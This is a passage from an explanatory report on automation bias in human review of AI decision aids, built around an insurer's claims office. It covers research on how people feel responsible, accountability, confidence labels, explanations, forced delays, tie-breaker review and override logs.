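| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was far off only for weak students with a strong aid, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. Their combined *d*′ with the aid was 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by following its every signal. The result recurred in a second experiment with 30 students, whose measured share was 43% against the same prediction of 12%. An insurer should therefore not treat a larger human share as a goal in itself.

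The second experiment also included an aid that was equally good at telling defective items from sound ones but signalled defects much more readily. Only about half its red signals were right. As predicted, the students relied on it much less, and their share of the responsibility rose to 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

Across the two experiments, the groups' average felt contribution correlated strongly with their measured contribution (0.94). In this simple task, with feedback after every item, people had a good sense of how much they were adding. But their opinion of the aid's ability explained the feeling better than their measured contribution did. If that holds in a claims office, praising the aid could make reviewers feel less involved even if they worked as before.

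These questions were about using a signal, and nobody suffered from a wrong answer, so the ratings are not evidence of how guilty people would feel about a mistake. The experiments also do not settle whether people hold others more responsible than themselves. Douer and Meyer report similar ratings for self and others, but only after converting them to a common scale. The questions also differed, because students rated their own *contribution* but rated whether "a human remains responsible" when judging another person.

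### Why a small share is not an excuse

A person's share of the information in a decision differs from their moral responsibility for it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people overseeing a system are morally responsible if they meet three conditions. They must have *causal power*, so they can change what the system does or its effects; *epistemic access*, so they know enough about the situation to see what to do; and *self-control*, so they can decide on an action and carry it out.

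The reviewer who approves every claim unread scores 0 in Douer and Meyer's model but may meet all three conditions. The refuse button worked, the plumber's report was in the file, and nothing stopped the reviewer from opening it. The low score results from the reviewer's choice not to read, so it can hardly excuse that choice.

The conditions are not met if the office quietly reverses refusals, the report is missing from the file, or the reviewer has 30 seconds per claim. Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control, and give the example of a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. On that account, some automation bias reduces a person's responsibility as well as causing errors, because an employer can design a job that hardly anyone could do attentively. But inattention would be a weak defence for a reviewer who was alert and wanted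 to finish early.

The objection is mostly to how people might use the score, because Douer and Meyer already distinguish causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. Their model is better suited to judging a job than the person doing it. If even an ideal reviewer would score close to 0, the insurer should ask why it employs one. The insurer has to find out what a particular reviewer could have known and done before it can decide whether that reviewer deserves blame.

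### Whether AI support weakens the feeling of responsibility

People tend to feel less responsible when they share a task, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Check the box!* describes it as a possible cause of automation bias, because people may delegate responsibility to a machine as they do to colleagues. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more wrong instructions, but she asked them only after they had finished.

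*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a 2026 online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. Some also saw explanations of the advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and transparency by itself was associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and assign it more of the responsibility, and these were in turn associated with more such switches. The researchers varied only the explanations, so people already inclined to follow the AI may also have been inclined to hold it responsible.

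Accepting responsibility does not necessarily make people more vigilant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI diminishes the sense of responsibility, but its evidence includes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility. Their sense of agency, or of being in control, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. Similarly, a reviewer could sincerely accept responsibility for every payment without opening the files.

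*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when software narrows a person's choices. The 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. In the first nine situations, the correct action was among those still available.

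Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had caused it less and had known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. Participants with one option also made more accurate decisions, as expected when they had no other option to choose, but cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

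Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. However, every action in the last situation led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. If participants were thinking of that crash when they answered, those with several options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. The feeling may have depended on having a choice, whether or not it could make a difference.

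That would make it easy to make people feel responsible without giving them any real influence. Even participants with one option could reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing could not save the drone. Sterz and colleagues call such choices *pseudo-options*. A "refuse" button that sends the claim back to the same aid would also be a pseudo-option.

### People who take more responsibility with an AI

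*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite of diffusion of responsibility. In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some studies they imagined themselves as that person. The other member was either an AI or another human.

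| Study and scenario | Whose responsibility | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: serious harm | Another person's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: minor harm | Another person's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: discrimination | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

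People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI. They did this even when it increased their own responsibility, though in the fourth study they assigned themselves less than they assigned someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In their account, people see an AI as confined by its instructions and the human as able to have acted differently. Their second study supported this explanation. Later studies found no support for two others, that an AI threatens people's self-worth or that it seems to lack a mind.

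These results are consistent with the idea that AI weakens responsibility, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI only with a colleague. Someone working alone has nobody to share responsibility with, so adding an AI could reduce the responsibility that person feels, and adding a colleague could reduce it even more. An insurer that replaces a second human assessor with an AI might find that its remaining reviewer feels more responsible, while one that gives an AI to a reviewer who had always worked alone might find that the reviewer feels less responsible.

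The researchers did not publish their analysis plan for the studies in advance, and participants only imagined the mistake. A real reviewer facing a disciplinary hearing has a much stronger motive to blame the computer.

The effect may also depend on not knowing who was at fault. In *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, 628 people judged humans and machines that had either followed or broken the relevant rules. They assigned blame according to who had broken a rule, regardless of whether that was the human or the machine, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Colleagues may judge the reviewer less harshly if the insurer can establish that the aid's summary left out the plumber's date.

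### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Public discussion then focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how the automation had prepared them for that moment.

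In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, members of the public divided responsibility for a crash among the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people judged a supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous. Appointing someone to supervise an AI can therefore lead people to blame them for harm, whether or not supervision can prevent it.

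In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) compared blame with calculated influence at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk tanks is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk, and cleaning the tank ruins the milk. Since there are about 144 correct alerts a day, the chance that any given alert is false is 0.025%.

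Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. At that accuracy, the chance of a false alert is only 0.22% even when the operator believes that the tank still holds milk. Wrongly cleaning a tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless trip to look inside costs 750 in lost production. Checking is worthwhile under the override rule only if the chance of a false alert exceeds 13% (750/5,790). The operator should therefore follow every alert, which makes the operator's responsibility zero in the model.

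The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory:

- **Following a false alert on a full tank.** The loss was 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought that the person on duty bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and a production worker all held that person fully or almost fully responsible.
- **Following a false alert on a partly used tank.** The loss was 2,000 shekels, and the alert was more plausible because someone had filled the tank hours earlier. The supervisor and the two managers now assigned only part of the responsibility, while the production worker still assigned all of it.
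- **Checking an alert that proved correct.** The delay cost 750 shekels. Most respondents thought that checking had been right, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the person responsible for the loss.

An operator in this factory could expect blame both for following the alert and for doubting it. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how common such judgements are. The supervisor's complaint about the first incident was also not unreasonable, since the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called. But the call looks obviously worthwhile only to someone who knows that this alert was false. Even if calling exposed every false alert, it would save only about 1.3 shekels per alert (0.025% of 5,040), so calling every time would waste more than it saved.

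For the claims reviewer, by contrast, the aid is wrong on 5% of claims and the file often contains evidence of the error, so a reviewer who misses one may really have failed to make a useful correction. The insurer would create a moral crumple zone if it required reviewers to sign off on every payment without giving them time to read the files.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with an AI

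Jurors judge a decision after they know how it turned out. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked members of the US public to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Although the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it.

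The difference may be partly justified, because an AI warning is evidence that should prompt a second look. But jurors know that this warning was correct, while a radiologist also sees many false ones. Fear of a lawsuit gives a radiologist another personal reason to report whatever the AI marks, even when their own reading gives good grounds to dismiss it.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), mock jurors judged doctors whose patients came to harm after treatment. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, doctors gained no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Jurors seem to consider both the AI's advice and doctors' normal practice, so how much blame a claims reviewer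 risks may also depend on the office's usual practice.

Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with one another, which could weaken or strengthen these effects.

### Making people answer for their decisions

*Accountability* is an obligation to explain and justify one's decisions, and people who know about it beforehand can change how they work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect on students doing a simulated flight task. They made some students accountable for overall performance, some for the accuracy of their responses, and others for narrower goals such as speed or staying on target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for the narrower goals did not have that benefit.

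The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are accountable for. An insurer that reviews its staff every month on how many claims they close makes them accountable for speed, and can't expect this to make them catch more of the aid's errors. It would do better to question them about the accuracy of a sample of their decisions.

Being held accountable may affect professionals less than students. In an experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability made no clear difference. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

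Telling people that they are responsible also seems to have little effect. In the personnel-selection experiment in *Check the box!*, participants who were informed of their responsibility for the decision did not verify the system's recommendations more thoroughly than the control group. With a reminder, unlike with accountability, nobody later asks for an explanation. Putting "you are responsible for this decision" on the claims screen would probably do little except help the insurer blame the reviewer afterwards.

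Accountability can also make reviewers more cautious without making them better at finding errors. If the manager asks for an explanation only after an override goes wrong, the safest course for reviewers is to follow the aid. Reviewers who are questioned only after a payment goes wrong can protect themselves by refusing more claims. Asking about a random sample of decisions avoids both incentives. It also lets a reviewer who had no time to read the plumber's report say so, and the manager would then know to look at the workload.

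## Interface changes that aim to get errors caught

Accountability affects what reviewers expect to happen after a decision. The insurer can also change how reviewers decide, by altering what the aid shows, when it appears and who examines which claims. For any such change, it matters whether people override more wrong advice, whether they follow less right advice, and how much time it takes. A rise in overall accuracy doesn't show either of the first two, because people can become more accurate just by following more advice, both right and wrong.

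### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

An explanation gives people a reason to agree with the aid whether or not the aid is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. It also describes a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians a biased AI, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

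In Vasconcelos and colleagues' harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance by making answers easier to check. An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the advice is wrong. The matching separate assessments in the used-car experiment looked the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The plumber's date can expose the error because it contradicts the recommendation to pay.

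Links to sources are a popular way to make a language model's answers checkable. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such links with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers, and links to the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could then change their own answer.

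Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before seeing it | Physicians right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

Compared with working alone, physicians gained far more on the questions CORA got right than they lost on the ones it got wrong. If they had accepted every CORA answer, they would have been right 87.5% of the time.

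Physicians who started with the right answer mostly abandoned it when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases (65%), compared with 2 of 25 (8%) when no citation seemed supportive. They also accepted more corrections when they saw support, switching from a wrong answer to CORA's right one in 77% of cases, compared with 34% without it. With apparent support, they switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice.

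These groups are small, and they depend on the physicians' own ratings. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated its sources more generously. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show whether answers without them would have done less harm. It was also reasonable for physicians to give weight to the citations. When most of the physicians rating a question saw support in at least one source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw none.

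A textbook passage can support a diagnosis in general and still not fit the patient. In the claims office, a link to the policy clause on burst pipes would show that the policy covers them, but not when this leak began. The insurer should therefore link to evidence in the claimant's file, preferably the items most likely to prove the recommendation wrong.

Such evidence is not always available. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, question how often real work meets the conditions under which explanations reduced overreliance. They also cite an experiment in which interactive explanations, which people could explore for themselves, did not reduce overreliance.

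### Confidence scores

An aid can also show its confidence in each answer. This confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the aid is right. For example, the aid should be right on 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. But the claims aid, which is right on 95% of claims, could report 95% every time and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find an error. Suppose it instead reports 99% on 900 claims and 59% on the other 100, and both figures are accurate. The second group then contains about 41 of the 50 errors, so the reviewer knows which claims to read closely.

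*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, studied what people do when an AI's confidence is misleading. In the study, 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was misleading on seven (low when right, high when wrong) and was medium on five.

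In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness and by only 2 when it did not. When people started with the right answer and received wrong advice, the ratio of giving up their answer to keeping it was 0.14 if the AI's confidence was low and 0.46 if it was high, so confident errors misled people more. When the AI correctly advised people to change a wrong answer, the ratio of rejecting the correction to accepting it was 0.53 if the AI was confident and 5.96 if it was unsure, so people mostly rejected right advice that came with low confidence.

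A confidence label can therefore improve both kinds of decision or damage both. But every participant saw accurate and misleading labels from the same AI in one session, so the experiment did not compare a well-calibrated aid with a badly calibrated one. The two kinds of label were split eight to seven, so participants could not have learned whether to trust them. The results show what people do when they take a label at face value. Everyone also solved the puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from which puzzles had which label.

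The insurer should check the aid's confidence scores against old claims before showing them to reviewers. In Xu and colleagues' study, a language model's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify its errors. Showing such a score would give reviewers a new reason to accept some of the mistakes.

People can combine even an accurate score badly with what they already believe. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test of this with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the whole pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's perfectly calibrated probability that the card was red and could revise their guess.

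The researchers varied which cards players saw, which changed how well the players' confidence aligned with the AI's. The two are *aligned* if the chance of red never falls when both the player and the AI become more confident of red. In the worst-aligned group, that chance fell by as much as 20 percentage points as both became more confident, compared with at most 6 points in the best-aligned group. Among players whose first guess was the poorer bet, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often.

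Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then adjusted the AI's probabilities for the worst-aligned group, using data on how confident earlier players had been. This raised the share of good final guesses by about 2 percentage points. To try it, the insurer would have to ask reviewers how sure they were before showing them the advice, which takes time on every claim. The gain measured so far is too small by itself to justify the extra time.

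### Simplified scores

Showing less information can sometimes improve decisions. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. Some saw no AI advice, some saw an AI's numerical risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants earned $0.10 for each correct decision.

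Showing a range instead of an exact probability is meant to stop people from misusing probabilities in the middle of the scale. Suppose an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, which is enough to justify a loan, but a nervous officer who sees 55% refuses. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the officer can't distinguish this applicant from one with a 90% chance and is more likely to approve both.

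The 50% threshold worked best. Participants who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than people with the full score. In a separate choice, more than half the participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score.

However, these specialists' own reading of the application did not help to predict repayment once they had the AI's score. No override of the AI's implied recommendation was warranted, so they probably became more accurate by following it more often. That is a good result for a lender in this position, but it isn't evidence that people catch more errors.

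A claims reviewer may know something the aid does not, such as the plumber's date. Reducing the score to "pay" or "refuse" then hides whether a recommendation is doubtful or nearly certain, which the reviewer needs to know to decide where to look. If the insurer simplifies the score anyway, 50% would be the wrong threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong set their threshold where someone relying only on the AI should change their decision, which is at 50% when both kinds of correct decision are rewarded equally, as they were in their study. With the losses used earlier and no cost of correction, the insurer should refuse a claim when the chance that it is invalid exceeds 17%, so "pay" should appear only when the chance that it is valid is above 83%.

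### Withholding unreliable advice

Withholding the recommendation on cases where the aid is likely to be wrong improves decisions only if people decide better without it. In the example with two confidence levels, the aid is right on 59 of the 100 claims where it is least sure. The insurer should hide the recommendation if unaided reviewers would get 80 of those claims right, but hiding it would add nine mistakes if they would get only 50 right.

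In Xu and colleagues' study, the model was right more often than people working alone, even on the questions where it was least confident, so withholding those answers would have lowered accuracy. Trained reviewers might do better on claims, and the insurer can find out by having some of them decide the claims where the aid's confidence is lowest without using it.

Withholding advice could also save reading time. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to complete them.

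An aid can also direct people's attention without giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that leads pathologists to the parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without revealing whether the model predicts one. The designers set it to flag even slightly suspicious areas, so that a pathologist who finds nothing in them can be fairly sure the rest is clear. The pathologist can still make an error of omission if the system fails to flag a tumour.

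### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer before they see the aid's helps measure reliance, and it can also keep them from closing cases too early. However, they tend to keep their first answer even when the aid's correction is right.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used ten existing datasets to estimate how often people change their answer when an AI disagrees with them. The datasets covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 34% of the time. These figures don't compare showing advice first with showing it later.

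A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders, with the AI giving either the first or the second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians diagnosed better with either order than those using conventional resources. This average improvement does not show which order helps people catch more wrong advice.

The extra time depends on how much reviewers already read. A reviewer who examines every file before looking at the recommendation spends only the extra seconds needed to record a first answer. One who has been approving claims without reading them must now read all 1,000 files, and that reading produces the benefit.

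### Forced delays and checks

Asking for a decision first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in an influential 2021 study. Other versions make people wait before the recommendation appears, or before they can move on to the next case. Zhang and colleagues conclude from several studies that these methods are effective but make systems less pleasant to use. They also object that people get no help from the AI while forming their own judgement.

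A delay adds the same time to every claim, whether the aid is right or wrong. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 1,000 claims takes more than eight hours, or ten minutes for each of the 50 wrong recommendations. Delaying only the 100 claims on which the aid is least confident would take 50 minutes and still cover 41 of the 50 errors, if the aid's confidence is as informative as in the example. Reviewers can also wait out the delay without checking the claim, so requiring them to enter the date of the damage from the plumber's report would be a better use of the 30 seconds.

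Whether a forced check helps depends on why people follow wrong advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish *weak* automation bias, where people never consult the available contrary evidence, from *strong* automation bias, where they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. Making reviewers open the plumber's report would address only the weak form. To make people reflect on a system's advice, the paper proposes *reflection machines*, which question users about their decisions, and *defeaters*, which give them reasons to doubt the recommendation.

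A defeater, or reason to doubt the recommendation, could read "the leak may have started before the policy did" on the claims screen. It would help if the aid's designers could generate such warnings mainly for wrong recommendations, because if every claim came with one, reviewers would either override more right advice or learn to ignore the warnings.

### A trial of warnings for physicians using ChatGPT

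After their earlier trial of physicians using ChatGPT, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy and posted the results as a preprint in June 2026. The participants were 72 physicians trained in AI. The trial's registration required at least ten hours of this training, including practice in evaluating a model's answers.

Each physician worked through six written cases in random order, in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each case. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. They had generated all six in advance so that differences in how physicians question a chatbot would not affect the results.

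A control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw a *behavioural nudge*, a prompt intended to influence decisions without restricting them. It had two parts:

- **A general accuracy figure.** The top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes.
- **A rating for the case.** Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation. Physicians saw the average as a number and a coloured light. Red meant that it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

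Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The treatment group's average score was 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

In the earlier trial, physicians given partly wrong recommendations scored 14 points lower than those given unaltered ones, so the nudge may recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The confidence interval also includes effects too small to matter much.

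An average reasoning score doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or did both. The warnings should have helped with the three flawed cases, but an orange or red light on a sound recommendation could have discouraged physicians from following it. The physicians also received both parts of the nudge together, so either one might have caused the improvement. The result is encouraging with regard to time, because both groups had sessions of the same length, about 75 minutes.

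The nudge might work less well outside the trial, because the coloured light depends on other models detecting the error. In the trial, the researchers introduced the errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, and a model that would have reached the right diagnosis could probably spot the alteration. In ordinary use, ChatGPT makes the errors itself. One of the three raters was the same model, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the light could be reassuring when the recommendation is wrong. It would then act like the confident errors in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles. Before adopting such a light, the insurer should check what colour it would have shown on the claims aid's real past mistakes.

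### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

The remedies so far still require people to tell good advice from bad. The *hybrid confirmation tree* avoids this. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer chooses between the two.

Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice using the ten datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. They took judgements made without AI, formed every possible pair of a first judge and a tie-breaker, and calculated how often the result would have been right. The method was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases.

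The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right, in which the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. The tree was 11.9 points less accurate than they were when the AI was wrong. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time if it was right, about twice as often as people change their own minds. But tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, while people whose own answer was right rejected it 80% of the time.

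Tie-breakers did so badly on the AI's errors because people often find the same cases hard. Such cases may also never reach a tie-breaker, because if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the two agree and nobody looks again.

In the claims office example, suppose unaided reviewers are right on 80% of the claims that the aid gets right. On the 50 claims that it gets wrong, they are also right 80% of the time if their errors are unrelated to the aid's, but only 50% of the time if they share some of its errors. The table compares using the tree with having reviewers decide before they see the advice, assuming that these reviewers then keep or change their answers at the rates Berger and colleagues estimated. All recommendations are to pay, and the losses are the same as before.

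| Method | Reviewers right where the aid is wrong | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Second reviews | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide, then see advice | 80% | 32 | 125 | 0 | 5,880 |
| Tie-breaker | 80% | 32 | 38 | 230 | 3,260 |
| Decide, then see advice | 50% | 20 | 125 | 0 | 6,960 |
| Tie-breaker | 50% | 12.5 | 38 | 215 | 5,015 |

With unrelated errors, the tree catches as many of the aid's mistakes as the other method and makes far fewer needless overrides. With shared errors, it catches fewer, and its loss is about the same as the 5,000 from following every recommendation, even before counting what the insurer pays for the reading. The figures for reviewers who see the advice may be too pessimistic, because the AI in Berger's data was right on only 77% of cases and people might defer more to an aid that is right on 95%.

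In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the tree helped the least accurate people most, improving their results by 8 points over advice, compared with 1.9 points for the most accurate. But a poor tie-breaker could make the tree worse than ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving tie-breaking to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

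Explaining the AI's advice did not usually close the gap in accuracy. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone on that task were right 51% of the time, so they were practically guessing and could not break ties reliably.

Nobody in this research worked in a tree. A first reviewer who knows that a colleague will see every disagreement might read less carefully, and a tie-breaker who learns which answer came from the AI might defer to it. The tree also used more reviewer hours than the method it beat. A fairer test would give both methods the same hours, for instance by having a second person check some of the decisions made with advice.

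### Supporting the decision without recommending one

An aid can also help people gather and compare facts but leave the conclusion to them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. When a flight can't reach its destination, pilots must choose another airport based on fuel, weather, runways and the nature of the emergency.

Each pilot used one of four versions of a support system. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second, called continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, during normal flight and adjusted the highlights when an emergency occurred, but it made no recommendations. The third combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency, and the fourth only listed the facts about each airport.

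In separate scenarios, the pilots faced an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination, Hamburg. The last scenario contained a trap, because the system recommended Hanover for its good connections to Hamburg without accounting for the other flights that would also divert there. In the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover had filled up.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system considered, and that pilots decided faster when this support was combined with recommendations. Neither finding is secure, because an average of only eight pilots used each version. In the Hamburg scenario, at least seven pilots in every group came up with their own options, whatever the system had listed first, so the versions hardly differed on that measure. The researchers had told all the pilots that the AI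 ignored anything not shown in its table and had encouraged them to think beyond it. These instructions may have kept the pilots from considering only what the system did.

The reported time saving does not account for any preparation during normal flight, because the researchers started the clock when a pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode. Moving work to a quiet period is valuable in a cockpit, where an emergency leaves little time, but a claims office with a permanent queue would save no time by doing so.

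A claims aid built on this principle would show the damage date, the policy start date and the amount claimed, and highlight any that conflict. It would not give the reviewer a recommendation, such as "pay", to accept. The reviewer could still miss anything the aid failed to highlight, so the insurer's tests would need to include deliberate omissions as well as wrong recommendations.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

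If its tests reveal more than one fault, the insurer should first reduce the effort of correcting errors. A reviewer who gains nothing by correcting an error has no reason to look for one, however good the display. The most direct evidence comes from Beck and colleagues' study using emissions tables, where people who could reject a figure without typing a replacement made more corrections, both right and wrong.

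| Fault | Remedy tested | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Time and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early closure | Own judgement before advice | People mostly keep a right answer | People often reject a correction | Every file needs a full reading |
| Early closure | Forced delay | Less overreliance | Unclear | A wait on every case |
| Early closure | Highlighted facts without a recommendation | Unclear, with very small groups | Unclear | Faster in an emergency when combined with recommendations |
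| Poor discrimination | Explanations that are easy to check | Less overreliance in mazes | Unclear | Depends on how quickly people can verify them |
| Poor discrimination | Confidence labels | More overrides if the label is low, fewer if it is high | More followed if the label is high, fewer if it is low | A few seconds |
| Poor discrimination | Score reduced to yes or no | Unclear | Probably more followed | About 7% faster |
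| Poor discrimination | Accuracy figure and coloured light | Unclear, though reasoning scores rose | Unclear | No longer session needed |
| Poor discrimination | Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | Fewer errors caught | More right answers accepted | A second person in 22–49% of cases |
| Costly correction | Rejecting advice without supplying the right answer | More overrides | More needless overrides | Less work for each correction |

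## Training, monitoring and rules once the aid is in use

A remedy that works in a trial can stop working later, as reviewers get used to the aid, the aid changes and the queue grows. The insurer therefore has to keep measuring whether the remedy works. The easiest record to consult is the override log, which lists every recommendation a reviewer rejected.

### What an override log leaves out

An override log records the corrections people made but not the ones they missed. In the records, an error the reviewer missed looks the same as a correct recommendation the reviewer accepted. Suppose the log shows 30 overrides in 1,000 claims, and a senior assessor confirms that all 30 were warranted. The reviewer caught every error if the aid was wrong 30 times, but only half of them if it was wrong 60 times.

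Trends in the number of overrides are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 40 a month to 20, the aid may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output.

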